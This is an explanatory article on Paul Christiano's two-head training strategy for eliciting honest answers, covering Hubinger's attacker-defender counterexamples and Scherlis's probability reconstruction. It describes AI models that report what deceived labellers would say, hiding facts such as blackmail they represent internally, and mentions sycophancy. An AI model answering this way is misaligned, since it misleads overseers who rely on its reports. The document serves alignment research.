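# The two-head strategy for training models to answer questions honestly

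## The problem of predicted human answers, and Christiano's proposal

The two-head strategy is a way to train a machine-learning model to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), proposed it in 2021. One of the model's two output parts, or heads, gives the honest answer, and the other gives the answer a human would give. Training requires the two to match on questions that humans answer reliably. In July 2021 Evan Hubinger restated the proposal more precisely and then criticized it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, drawing on his work with Christiano. Adam Scherlis found both Christiano's and Hubinger's posts confusing. On 11 January 2022 he published an explanation that rebuilds the strategy from elementary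 probability on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about alignment.

### Two models with the same training answers

In Christiano's example, a model receives video of the last few days and answers questions in ordinary language about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, developers cut the video at some moment and ask people what happened afterward. Each training example consists of a video, a question and a human's answer, and the model learns to produce that answer.

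Suppose that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and that the model predicts well enough to represent the blackmail somewhere in its internal computation. The developers want to hear about the blackmail when they ask about Alice, but whether they do depends on what the model learned. The world model is the part that represents what is happening and what will happen. The *intended model* consists of a world model and a translation from it into natural language, so it reports the blackmail when asked about Alice. The *instrumental model* has much the same world model, which includes the people who label the training data, and it answers by predicting what those people would write. If the blackmailer has fooled them, the instrumental model answers that Alice is fine, even though its world model includes the blackmail.

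On questions that people answer correctly, both models give the same answers. Training scores on those questions can't tell them apart.

Christiano had described the intended model as giving "the real answer", but a commenter on his post saw no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The commenter argued that humans set the whole thing up, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But he replied that everyone accepts that humans can be mistaken or manipulated, so everyone can see that imitating them differs from answering honestly. He gave the example of someone who enters a data centre, gets control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and edits the logs to remove every trace of the visit. A model that answers "no one entered" is wrong, and imitating people who trust the logs is one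 way to produce that answer.

The commenter replied with a milder case, in which the question is about a security breach and the only person in the building was an authorised employee. Answering "no one entered" seems reasonable there. This is a fair point about how loosely words can be used, but it doesn't justify the answer about the intruder, which is false on any sensible reading of the question. The intruder is the kind of case Christiano cared about.

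### Why training may find the instrumental model

Many people expect training to find the intended model without special help. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's posts in the Alignment Newsletter, observed that "answer as well as you can" feels like a much simpler rule than one that involves predicting the questioner, and that this view seems common among machine-learning researchers. Christiano doubted it because the instrumental model may be simpler to specify and because it fits the labels even where they are wrong.

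One model is "cheaper" than another if it costs fewer bits under a *simplicity prior*, a probability distribution over models that gives simpler models more weight. A model's cost in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its prior probability. A model with prior probability 1/1,024 costs 10 bits, and every extra bit halves the probability. Among models that fit the data equally well, the cheapest one is the most probable result.

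The simplicity prior is a stand-in for what training real neural networks tends to find, and the arithmetic below is only as reliable as that approximation. In the classical theory, a program's probability falls exponentially with its length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong prior of this kind. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses experiments in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and found that simple functions dominated, whichever distribution they drew the parameters from. But these were Boolean functions in a fully connected network, which is far from a system that watches video and understands blackmail. Another of Christiano's commenters objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, moves through the space of parameters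 in small steps and does not "spend bits".

With that caveat, the complexity argument starts from the fact that both models need the world model. Once the world model is good enough to predict people, the instrumental model needs little more than a pointer to the part that represents what the labellers would write down. Hubinger describes this as treating the question as a string of characters. The model looks up how the human in its world model responds to that string, and only the simulated human has to understand it. The intended model has to convert the question into a statement about the world and convert the result back, which takes a great many rules for the meaning of natural language. These rules don't compress well.

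Hubinger was not sure that this gap is real. A world model that includes humans already contains a lot of information about language. He thought it very plausible that the intended model could reuse this information, in which case a plain simplicity prior would favor neither the intended model nor the instrumental one. He also gave two situations in which this reuse fails. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meaning of words from it. If it represents people at a higher level, with a procedure for reasoning in language, that procedure will include human mistakes and biases. The simplest way to reuse the procedure is to copy those too, and the result would behave just like the instrumental model. He therefore worked on the assumption that the problem exists, as did Christiano.

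The trouble with wrong labels is separate, and a better prior does not cure it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected cost of a model, leaving out a constant that is the same for every model, as

total cost = bits to describe the model + n × (average extra bits per label),

where n is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how badly the model predicts each label. The description cost stays fixed while the other term grows with n. With enough data the best predictor of the labels wins, however complicated it is. They tested this with networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The images also carried a colour that was an easy but unreliable clue, and watermarks that predicted the label well but took many bits to memorise. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved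 between these features along the path that the formula predicts.

As an invented example, suppose that a clever prior gives the intended model a head start of 9,000 bits and that labellers err on one question in a thousand. On each error, the intended model loses 10 bits relative to the instrumental model, because it gave the human's wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while the instrumental model predicted it. The head start is gone after 900 errors, which takes 900,000 labels.

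This only works for errors that the model can predict. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model, trained on labels from a weaker one, avoided some of the weaker model's errors without ever seeing the truth. That is evidence for the optimists, though the strong model did not avoid all of the errors. Harris and colleagues argue that systematic errors are the ones training gives models an incentive to learn. Their example is sycophancy, where the simple rule of agreeing with the user greatly reduces training loss. A blackmailer who reliably fools the labellers also produces systematic errors.

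### Step 1: making the intended head pay for itself

Christiano's proposal has three steps, and the first considers only how many bits each model takes to specify. For illustration, he supposed that the world model takes N bits, with N equal to a trillion, the intended head 10,000 bits and the instrumental head 1,000. A model with only the intended head then takes N + 10,000 bits, and one with only the instrumental head takes N + 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference is tiny next to a trillion, but both models include the world model, so only the difference affects their relative probability. The instrumental model is 2^9,000 times as probable, a ratio with about 2,700 digits.

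Christiano thought the intended model has to specify language twice, first in its world model, which contains people who use language, and again in its head. The instrumental model specifies only the people and gets the language from them. He wanted to do the reverse, specifying language in the intended head and using it to recover much of the description of the people.

To do that, he gave one model both heads, sharing a single world model, and imagined filling in its parameters in two stages. The first stage draws both heads and part of the world model at random from the simplicity prior, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. If that part is half the world model, this stage requires N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage draws the rest, including those facts, and adds another N/2 bits. So far the total is N + 11,000 bits, which is more than either head requires alone.

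The reduction in bits comes from the *agreement condition*. In the second stage, the procedure discards draws until it finds one for which the two heads give the same answers on a chosen set of questions. If one draw in 1,024 survives, each survivor becomes 1,024 times as probable as before, so it takes 10 fewer bits to specify. In general, if a fraction f of the draws survives, the reduction is log₂(1/f) bits.

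The instrumental head reports what the people in the world model would say, while the intended head, already in place from the first stage, uses language correctly. The heads therefore agree only when the people in the world model also use language correctly, at least on the chosen questions. This is rare when the second stage fills in those people at random, because nearly all of the results are creatures whose words are unrelated to what is happening around them. For the strategy to work, real people have to answer the chosen questions correctly, or the right human model would fail the test. The questions also have to be varied enough that a wrong human model can't pass by luck.

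The intended head costs 10,000 bits, which is to say that a random draw from the simplicity prior has a chance of 2^-10,000 of producing correct language use. Suppose that a randomly drawn human has the same chance. Then the agreement condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

That equals the cost of the instrumental model alone.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that a randomly drawn human model is no better a source of correct language use than the simplicity prior. If one human model in 2^4,000 spoke correctly, agreement would be much less surprising, the saving would be 4,000 bits, and the total would be N + 7,000, still far more than the instrumental model needs. Christiano's example of how the assumption could fail, which he called silly, was a world model that runs physics forward from the big bang until language users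 evolve. People who evolved that way probably would use language correctly. He believed that such cases are fine when the strategy is combined with iterated amplification, a scheme in which people supervise an AI system with the help of other AI systems, but he left out the argument for this.

In principle, an ordinary simplicity prior could exploit the same redundancy by favoring a model that stores only the first stage and derives the second from the requirement that the heads agree. But that model would have to solve a hard search problem every time it answered a question. Christiano proposed moving the search into training, and he was optimistic that an efficient method existed.

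Step 1 removes the intended head's disadvantage but gives no reason for it to win. The second stage can always force agreement by building a copy of the intended head into the human part of the world model, using about 10,000 bits, so agreement is never much rarer than 2^-10,000. The saving can therefore at most offset the bits needed for the intended head. A commenter asked why the two heads would not come out identical, given that a copy adds almost no complexity under a simplicity prior. Two instrumental heads take about N + 1,000 bits together, agree automatically and save nothing, so they end up with exactly the same total as the pair that Christiano wanted.

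### Step 2: two ways of labelling

Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter illustrates Step 2 with a crude version. The developer trains a model on answers from an ordinary labelling process, then tests it on harder questions where that process gives wrong answers and a better one gives right answers. If the model fails, the developer starts again from scratch. A model that eventually passes has probably learned to answer honestly, because one that predicted the ordinary labellers' answers would have failed. This would take far too many restarts to be practical, so Christiano's version tries to make an honest model likely from the start.

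Christiano used two labelling processes. The simple one asks a person on the scene what is happening. The careful one (he calls it "complex") uses camera footage, answers from many people and traces from computer programs to work out the truth as well as possible, possibly with the help of machine-learning systems. It can also label hypothetical situations that a generative model makes up. A small dataset holds questions on which the simple process is right. A large dataset holds all of those plus some questions, perhaps a tenth as many, on which the simple process makes a mistake that the careful one catches. The agreement condition applies to the small dataset. The first head must also give the correct labels on the large one.

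There are now two kinds of instrumental head, one that predicts the simple labels and one that predicts the careful labels. Christiano put the simple head at 1,000 bits, the careful head at 2,000 and the intended head at 10,000, as before. Either position in the model could hold any of the three, which makes nine pairs:

| First head | Second head | Cost of the heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
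|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended | simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| intended | careful | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| intended | intended | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| careful | simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000, by assumption | above N + 1,000 |
| careful | careful | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| careful | intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| simple | any of the three | | | fails on the large dataset |

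The pair (intended, simple) is the least complex pair that fits the data. Its honest answers also always come from the first head, so the developers know which output to read.

The winning margin over (careful, careful) is 1,000 bits, all of it because the careful head takes more bits than the simple head. If predicting the careful labellers took no more bits than predicting a person on the scene, the margin would vanish. Christiano had a reason to expect a difference. When machine-learning systems help with the careful labels, predicting those labels means predicting systems as large as the model itself, which a model cannot do by brute simulation. His biggest worry was that the simple head might need similarly elaborate tricks to run efficiently.

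The saving from agreement also has to be close to the full 10,000 bits. If it were 8,900, the pair (intended, simple) would take N + 2,100 bits and lose to (careful, careful). So the small dataset, which contains only questions that an ordinary person gets right, has to determine at least nine tenths of what the intended head encodes about language. The pair (careful, simple) loses only if the two labelling processes agree on the small dataset in at least one in 2^1,000 random world models. Christiano expected them to agree often, since careful labellers mostly give the same answer as the person on the scene, but he called this assumption possibly "dicey" and the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic". Pairs outside the nine might do even better.

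Step 2 comes from an old intuition that if we are worried about blackmail, we should include correctly labeled cases of it in the training data. The usual reply is that the model will learn to predict whatever process produced those labels, and that people can't supply examples on which their own best process fails. Christiano's answer is to make that best process take more resources to predict. Nobody has to find its errors, provided that the honest head ends up needing fewer resources.

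### Step 3: keeping wrong labels out

All of this assumes that the labels match the intended model's answers, because even a small rate of predictable error favours the instrumental model in a large enough dataset. Christiano thought perfect labels were impossible and aimed for labels that "aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify". Suppose a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind another. If nothing in the model represents the hidden chair either, the wrong label does little harm. To avoid harmful errors, he suggested having people compare pairs of the model's answers instead of training it to imitate human answers directly. A comparison would enter the training data only when people were confident that one answer was better. They might also find out why a label was wrong by questioning the model, if they were willing to take its explanation seriously.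 He had no worked-out procedure for this step.

Christiano marked the post as work in progress and told most readers to wait for a simpler algorithm. He thought it "relatively unlikely" that almost any of the specifics would hold up in the long term, and he did not know whether the problem was a minor special case of alignment or one of its core difficulties.

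## Scherlis's explanation from elementary probability

Scherlis's explanation deals with Step 1 and starts with an abstract model that has two parts, a and b. A prior p(a, b) gives the probability of each combination. Someone wants to draw the model (a+, b+) from this prior, but another model, (a−, b−), is more probable, and the only way to check a draw is a data test D that both models pass. Drawing until a model passes D will therefore produce the unwanted model more often than the wanted one.

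### Redrawing b while a stays fixed

Scherlis adds a second test, G, which both models also pass. If b− is replaced by a random b while a− stays fixed, G will probably still hold, but if b+ is replaced in the same way while a+ stays fixed, G will probably fail. Scherlis assumes that p(G|a+) is smaller than p(G|a−), where p(G|a) is the probability that G holds when a is fixed and b is random.

A test that the wanted model passes less robustly doesn't look useful, but it works in a procedure with two loops:

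1. Draw a from the prior.
2. Draw b, given that a. If G fails, keep a and draw b again, until G holds.
3. If the result passes D, return it. Otherwise go back to 1 and draw a new a.

The inner loop never changes how often each a comes up. It only moves probability among the values of b that go with it, from those that fail G to those that pass. If G holds for a quarter of them, each survivor becomes four times as probable. So for any model that passes G, the probability of reaching D with it is

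p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G|a).

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let a+ have probability 0.1 and a− probability 0.9, and let b take 16 equally likely values, of which only one, b*, fits the data. G always holds for a−. For a+ it holds only at b*. Out of 1,600 draws of a, about 160 will be a+ and 1,440 will be a−, and the methods then compare as follows:

| Method | a+ models that fit | a− models that fit | Share of a+ |
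|---|---|---|---|
| Draw b once, keep what passes D | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Draw b once, keep what passes both G and D | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Redraw b until G holds, then keep what passes D | 160 | 90 | 64% |

The middle row is ordinary conditioning on G, which gives no gain because every model that fits the data passes G anyway. The gain comes entirely from redrawing b. When a+ comes with the wrong b, b is redrawn until it is b*. An a− with the wrong b passes G at once and then fails D.

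Scherlis called the property he needed from G "somewhat nonintuitive" and asked readers for simple cases. One reply used doors. Let G be "the door opens", and let b be the object someone uses to try to open it. Let a− be a door that opens with a push, so nearly any object works, and let a+ be a door with a complicated lock that needs one particular key. If someone tries one random object on each door and keeps only the doors that open, almost none of them will have locks. Under the two-loop procedure, someone who picks a locked door keeps trying objects until they find the right key.

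The same formula shows when the wanted model wins. After the procedure, its odds against the unwanted model are

[p(a+, b+) / p(a−, b−)] × [p(G|a−) / p(G|a+)].

In the example, the unwanted model starts 9 times as probable as a+, and the redrawing favours a+ by a factor of 16, so the final odds are 16 to 9 in favour of a+. If a+ had started with a probability of 1/17, the two would have tied. Christiano hoped for at most a tie from Step 1.

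The procedure boosts every a for which G rarely holds, though, and a+ may not be the only one. Scherlis noted that some third model could get a larger boost than the intended one. That can't happen in an example where a has only two possible values, but for a neural network a has a great many.

### The second-simplest solution

Before returning to honesty, Scherlis used the procedure to find the second-simplest solution to a problem. A simplicity prior favours the simplest solution, x−, so ordinary sampling will mostly return it. Suppose the second-simplest, x+, also passes every available test. Suppose also that both solutions rely on a shared component b, and that both work when b has the correct value b* but fail, in different ways, with almost any other value.

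The procedure now draws two solutions at once, so a is a pair. D requires at least one member of the pair to pass the tests, and G requires the two to give the same outputs. Without the inner loop, the most likely result is (x−, x−), since under a simplicity prior a second copy adds almost no complexity. But two copies agree whatever b is, so redrawing b doesn't make them more likely. The members of (x+, x−) agree almost only at b*, so agreement is rare and the boost from redrawing is large. If the boost outweighs the extra complexity of x+, this pair becomes more likely than (x−, x−). The procedure doesn't show which member is x+.

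The procedure finds the simplest solution that is, in Scherlis's phrase, "meaningfully distinct" from x−. A trivial rewrite of x− would not count as the second-simplest solution, because it would agree with x− for nearly every b and the pair would get almost no boost.

He suggested small experiments in image recognition and asked, "What's the second-simplest way to recognize a dog?" Perhaps the simplest way is by the texture of the fur and the next simplest is by the shape of the ears and muzzle. The shared component b would be the early layers of the network, which extract features from the photograph. Two heads that both use fur texture agree even if those layers produce meaningless features, whereas a head that uses fur and a head that uses shape agree only if the layers correctly detect both.

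Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained several heads to fit the same labelled examples in different ways. An additional training term rewards the heads for making statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the setting where the network will be used, and a little extra supervision then selects one head. This method needs examples on which the solutions make different predictions, such as shorn dogs or furry toys. Scherlis's procedure instead requires the heads to agree on real inputs, and gives extra probability to pairs that would have disagreed if the shared component had been different.

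The difference matters for question answering because rewarding disagreement would require questions that people get wrong, although nobody would have to label them. It would also give the second head no particular reason to be honest, because many answers differ from a human's and most of them are also false.

### Back to question answering

Scherlis then put the symbols back into Christiano's problem:

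| Symbol | Meaning in question answering |
|---|---|
| a | the machinery that turns a world model and a question into an answer, with one extra yes/no output |
| a+ | answers with the intended model; the extra output is yes when the instrumental model gives the same answer |
| a− | answers with the instrumental model; the extra output is always yes |
| b | the world model, or at least the part that describes people |
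| b+ and b− | the correct world model in both cases |
| D | the answers match the human labels |
| G | the extra output is yes on every training question |

For simplicity, he assumed that the human labels are all correct. He also said he was confused about where a ends and b begins in an actual network. The layers nearest the outputs probably belong to a, but nothing in a network's structure marks the rest of the boundary.

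The extra yes/no output is the *check head*, which Hubinger introduced in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. In Christiano's version, the prior depends on the two answer heads only through whether their answers match, so one answer head and one check head can replace them. The first answer head stays the same, and the check head outputs yes exactly when the two answers are equal. In the other direction, the second answer head can be recovered by copying the first when the check head outputs yes and giving a different answer when it outputs no.

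The two forms are exactly equivalent, but Scherlis found them useful for different purposes. The form with two answer heads makes the basic idea easier to see because the pair is nearly an instance of the second-simplest-solution algorithm, with the instrumental head as x−, the intended head as x+ and the world model as b.

The version with the check head is better for finding faults in the strategy. In the abstract version, someone outside the model chooses G. In a network, training depends only on outputs, so it can require the check head to output yes but can't control what the check head computes. As Hubinger explained, the model can impose any condition on its second-stage parameters, and this adds only the complexity of specifying that condition. The intended model's condition is complex because comparing its answers with the instrumental model's requires a description of the instrumental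 model too. a− can instead use a simpler condition that is also rarely true, and the main counterexamples to the strategy consist of such conditions.

A commenter asked Hubinger why the model wouldn't simply make its check head always return yes. It can, and the result is the ordinary instrumental model. Hubinger answered that this saves bits in the first stage but gives up the saving in the second, where the human part of the world model then takes its full number of bits to specify. Whether always returning yes takes fewer bits overall depends on whether the second-stage saving makes up for the bits needed to specify the intended head and its check.

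### From sampling to training

Nobody could run the two-loop procedure on a real model. With Christiano's numbers, one human model in 2^10,000 would pass the agreement condition, so the inner loop would need on average 2^10,000 draws to find a single a+. Scherlis used rejection sampling (drawing at random and discarding what fails) only as a stand-in for gradient descent. He treated ordinary training as roughly like drawing a network from a prior, conditional on its fitting the data, with the prior set by the architecture and the optimiser. He called the approximation "obviously not airtight".

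In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), he and Nora Belrose estimated how large a region of parameter space behaves like a given trained network. Networks that had overfitted and generalised badly sat in smaller regions. This is consistent with training reaching each solution with probability roughly proportional to the space it occupies, as the rejection-sampling picture requires. But this evidence concerns ordinary training, which has only one loop, and Scherlis said that the two-loop version "looks even less like normal ML training".

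Christiano did write down an objective for it. The parameters start at θ₀, the first stage moves them to θ₁, and the second stage moves them to θ₂, the parameters of the finished network. Training looks for the θ₁ and θ₂ that maximise

L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ′ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ′)) dθ′.

L(θ₂) is the log probability that the first head gives to the correct labels, so it corresponds to D. The two squared distances are the prior. One commenter wondered how distances could be added to log probabilities, and another pointed out that penalising squared distance amounts to assuming a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior, whose logarithm is a squared distance plus a constant. C(θ₂) is the average difference between the two heads' answers on the training set, and λ is a large number that makes the penalty for disagreement high.

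The last term serves the same purpose as the inner loop. The integral runs over every θ′ that the second stage could have produced from θ₁ and gives most weight to those for which the heads agree. Up to a constant factor, it is a smooth version of p(G|a). When agreement is rare, the integral is small, so subtracting its logarithm raises the objective. Without this term, the objective would be ordinary training with a penalty for disagreement, which corresponds to the middle row of the 16-value example, where a+ stayed at 10%.

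This term is also the hard one to compute, because each new θ₁ seems to require a whole new optimisation over θ′. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating between steps on θ₁ and steps on θ′, since the best θ′ should change only slowly as θ₁ changes. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) rely on the same assumption when they alternate between training one network to produce images and training another to tell those images from real ones. Christiano suggested updating θ₂ by gradient descent as usual, then changing θ₁ after each step to minimise C(new θ₂) − C(old θ₂). That difference is most negative when a step that improved the model also closed a wide gap between the heads, so θ₁ moves towards settings that keep that gap wide until the world model is right.

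He was fairly optimistic about the computation and less sure of the formula. One difficulty is that the formula penalizes squared distance. Moving a parameter by a distance d in one stage gives a penalty of d², while moving it halfway in each of the two stages gives 2 × (d/2)², or half as much. The objective therefore favors moving every parameter halfway in the first stage. The argument for Step 1 works best if the prior doesn't depend on how the change is divided between the stages. A penalty on absolute distance would have that property, since the total would be d however the change is split.

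A commenter proposed choosing the division by hand, so that θ₁ holds only the parameters of the two heads and θ₂ holds everything else. This looks simpler and would remove the incentive to split each parameter between the stages.

Christiano was more worried that gradient descent could reduce C by making the world model's world so simple that every question has a simple answer. To prevent this, he wanted to treat the intended head's answers as fixed when computing the gradient of C, so that only the instrumental head's answers would move towards agreement. He thought this change made the algorithm much more likely to work, but he felt "very uneasy" about it because the procedure would no longer correspond to a clear global objective.

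### Why the heads might not become identical

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a sharper version of the earlier question about identical heads. The commenter argued that if a procedure fills in parameters at random until two heads match, the heads will usually match because they compute the same function. The procedure would then be equivalent to drawing one head and copying it, except that it would square the prior on that function, since it has to draw the function twice. This would be disastrous in Christiano's example, because it would double the instrumental head's advantage from 9,000 bits to 18,000.

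The arithmetic is right for a procedure that fixes the world model first and then the heads. Hubinger agreed, but replied that the intended solution fixes the heads before the people in the world model. The heads therefore remain different functions of the world model's contents, even though they give the same answers on the chosen questions.

Another commenter compared the setup to contrastive learning, in which two networks learn to give matching outputs for related inputs, and noted that such networks rarely collapse into a useless shared solution. The comparison offers limited reassurance because, as the first commenter replied, those methods avoid collapse through specific features of their algorithms. One of them, BYOL, trains the network to predict the outputs of an older copy of itself, so a network that starts out uncollapsed tends to stay that way. In the two-head strategy, the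 corresponding protection is the discount for rare agreement, which works only if the discount is as large as Christiano supposed. After a long exchange, the first commenter accepted the reasoning behind the discount but still didn't see why it should be large enough to offset the complexity of the intended head, and was content to leave that question open.

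## Counterexamples to the two-head strategy

Scherlis pointed out that redrawing b can help an instrumental model as much as the intended one if the instrumental model has its own simple check that is rarely passed.

A small change to the 16-value example shows how much damage this can do. As before, a+ has probability 0.1, and its check passes only at b*, the one value of b that fits the data. Now split the remaining 0.9. A plain a−, whose check always passes, gets 0.6. Another version of a− gives the same answers, but its check also passes only at b*, and it gets 0.3. Out of 1,600 draws of a, the results are:

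| Value of a | Draws | Models that fit, b drawn once | Models that fit, b redrawn | Share after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+ | 160 | 10 | 160 | about 23% |
| plain a− | 960 | 60 | 60 | about 9% |
| a− with a check | 480 | 30 | 480 | about 69% |

Before the split, a+ made up 64% of the models that fit the data. Redrawing multiplies both a+ and the checking a− by 16, so the odds between them stay at the prior's 3 to 1 against a+. The procedure helps a+ only against rivals whose checks are easier to pass.

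### The contest between defender and attacker

Most of *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* is a search for such checks in a question-answering model. Hubinger set it up as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior that training could plausibly implement, and describes an honest model that is at least as probable under it as the instrumental model. The attacker then looks for a dishonest model that is more probable than the honest one, and may make any reasonable assumptions.

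Every model in the contest fits the training data perfectly, so only the prior can separate them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even with perfect feedback. The defender only needs a tie, because Step 2 is supposed to break it.

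In Hubinger's pseudocode, the world model turns an input into a set of basic facts, a deduction procedure derives further statements from them, and a head turns those statements into an answer. The defender's first stage leaves a "human-sized hole" in the world model, and the second stage fills it with a model of people.

With Christiano's numbers, the agreement condition has to save 10,000 bits for the defender to reach a tie. But if the simplest human model that passes the check takes k bits, the condition can save at most k bits, because the fraction of human models that pass can't be smaller than that model's probability.

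Hubinger usually treated the saving as equal to this ceiling. Christiano conjectured that this approximation is never off by more than a constant factor, but Hubinger didn't find that very comforting without a proof or an estimate of the factor. However, where Hubinger's argument relies heavily on the approximation, it requires only that the saving not exceed the ceiling, which is certain.

### Attacks on the original proposal

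The *bit-splitting* problem arises even with the plain instrumental model, which works with any division of the parameters between the two stages. The intended model works only with the heads in the first stage and the people in the second. If the prior makes that division unlikely, the intended model needs extra bits to specify it, and a defender who was hoping for a tie loses by that many bits. Hubinger let the defender assume that specifying the division takes no extra bits, but called the assumption "quite suspect".

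The next attack uses a *consistency check*. The attacker puts only the instrumental head and a check head in the first stage, and moves the whole world model to the second. The check head outputs yes if the world model is logically consistent when the deduction procedure runs on it. A random world model will usually fail, so each one that passes becomes much more probable. The attacker therefore gains probability for the whole world model, while the defender gained it only for the people in the model.

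Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that the consistency check takes 500 bits and that one world model in 2^50,000 passes it. The attacker's total is

N + 1,000 + 500 − 50,000 = N − 48,500,

far below the N + 1,000 that the intended model had reached.

The defender can copy the trick by moving the whole world model to the second stage and requiring both consistency and agreement between the heads. This adds 10,000 bits for the intended head. If one consistent world model in 2^10,000 also contains people who use language correctly, the agreement condition saves those 10,000 bits and the two sides tie. But such people may be more common in consistent worlds than in random ones. If they appear in one consistent world in 2^7,000, the condition saves only 7,000 bits and the defender loses by 3,000.

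Hubinger calls this the *composition problem*. The intended head has to be in the first stage, so the consistency check saves no bits on it. The people are in the second stage, and the consistency check may already have determined part of their language, in which case the defender can't save those bits again. Hubinger thought it "far from obvious" that the tie would still hold.

*Dataset conditioning* replaces the consistency check with a much more demanding one. Suppose that each input has two parts and that a good world model can predict one from the other, such as the second day of a video from the first. The attacker's check head outputs yes when the world model's prediction is correct. To pass on every training input, a world model has to contain most of what there is to know about the data, and the check reduces the complexity counted against the model for all of that knowledge.

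The defender can again add the agreement condition to the attacker's check. This time the condition may save no bits, because a world model that predicts the data probably already contains people who use language correctly. In that case, the intended model has to include a 10,000-bit head with no savings to offset it. Even if the defender drops the agreement condition and gives the intended model only the prediction check, the intended model is still at a 9,000-bit disadvantage, the same one Christiano started with. Hubinger considered this attack essentially fatal to the original proposal.

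### Requiring agreement on every input

The attack works because the check runs on the training data, which lets information about the data into the prior. To fix this, Hubinger proposed running the check on all possible inputs instead. The training data is then not used until the last step, when the procedure keeps only the models that match the human labels. Nobody can test every input, but he hoped that an adversary network, trained as in a GAN, could search for inputs on which the check fails.

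The two heads can't agree on everything, because the honest head is meant to answer some questions better than a human would. A commenter who knew no German asked whether the model would have to answer "I don't know" when asked to translate a German phrase. Hubinger replied that the repaired check passes if the heads agree or if a human couldn't be expected to answer the question correctly.

This makes the prediction attack much harder. Most possible inputs are nonsense, and no world model can predict one half of a nonsense video from the other. The attacker therefore has to restrict the prediction check to real inputs, which requires a test for whether an input is real. Hubinger thought that such a test might take about as many bits as the world model, since predicting which inputs will occur in the world is more or less what a world model does.

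But the attacker may not need to recognise every real input. Suppose the training data includes a public key and some documents signed with the matching private key. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can sign a new document. The attacker applies the prediction check only to signed inputs, which it can recognise with a short signature test.

Whether this works depends on the adversary. A perfect adversary could produce every string with a valid signature, and the attacker would save nothing. An adversary that has seen the training data can't sign anything new, but it can copy the signed documents it has seen. The world model must then predict those documents, and if people wrote them in ordinary language, it has to learn a good deal of language, which brings back the composition problem. The fix is to never show the adversary any training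 data. Hubinger conceded that this might make the method essentially impossible to implement, because it is hard to see how anyone would train such an adversary.

### Human models that make the check easy

The exemption has to cover the questions that a person *shouldn't be expected* to understand, which is a more complicated idea than the questions that the person in the world model actually gets wrong. If it covered these instead, every disagreement between the heads would be exempt and the check would always pass. The defender also can't exempt everything that isn't a real input, because the repair only works if recognising real inputs takes a great many bits. The defender had assumed that the right test needs almost no bits beyond those for the two heads, an assumption Hubinger called "somewhat sketchy".

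*Event avoidance* keeps the intended heads but changes the people in the world model. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. Working out what that person would do takes a lot of bits, and no such person appears in the training data. It may take far fewer bits to give people a disposition never to live that long. The changed people still fit the data, the world is simpler, and the heads no longer have to agree about million-year lives because nobody lives that long.

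If avoiding the event takes fewer bits than modelling it, the false human model is more probable than the true one. An honest head then helps little, because it will faithfully report what happens in a world whose people are modelled incorrectly. The problem probably affects Christiano's original version as well, but it is worse when the check covers all inputs, because these include many more strange events.

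The most extreme change is to fill the hole with a human who understands nothing. This human shouldn't be expected to answer any question, so every disagreement is exempt and the check always passes. Hubinger named this the *rocks for brains* problem.

A world model full of such people can't predict the training labels, so training won't return it. It does its damage through the ceiling on the saving. Suppose that a human with a rock for a brain takes 50 bits to specify. Then at least one human model in 2^50 passes the check, and the agreement condition can save at most 50 bits. The two-headed model takes at least

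N + 11,000 − 50 = N + 10,950

bits, even if the exemption test itself is free, and it loses to the instrumental model by 9,950.

In a footnote, Hubinger described a version that does fit the data. The honest head needs an accurate model of people to answer questions about them, but that model doesn't need to include their beliefs about anything else. The attacker can therefore use a human model that behaves normally on questions about other people but has no understanding of any other question. This omits nearly everything humans believe about the rest of the world, which could make the model much simpler.

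Hubinger considered the "rocks for brains" counterexample basically fatal to the repair. He called the choice of what to check a "pick your poison" situation, because checking only the training data leaves the strategy open to the dataset conditioning counterexample, while checking all inputs leaves it open to rocks for brains.

### Partial remedies

Hubinger had a suggestion for each of these problems but didn't completely solve any of them. Bit-splitting might not arise under some priors, such as one that penalizes absolute instead of squared distance, but he didn't think either penalty was a great model of what networks prefer. He suggested a network that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, so that both stages could be as large as needed.

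To address the composition problem, he proposed using more than two stages. An early round would impose consistency, a later one would specify the intended head given a consistent world model, and another would impose agreement. The intended head could then also benefit from the discount from consistency. He hadn't worked this out in detail, and he warned that the conditions could be extremely hard to implement in machine learning.

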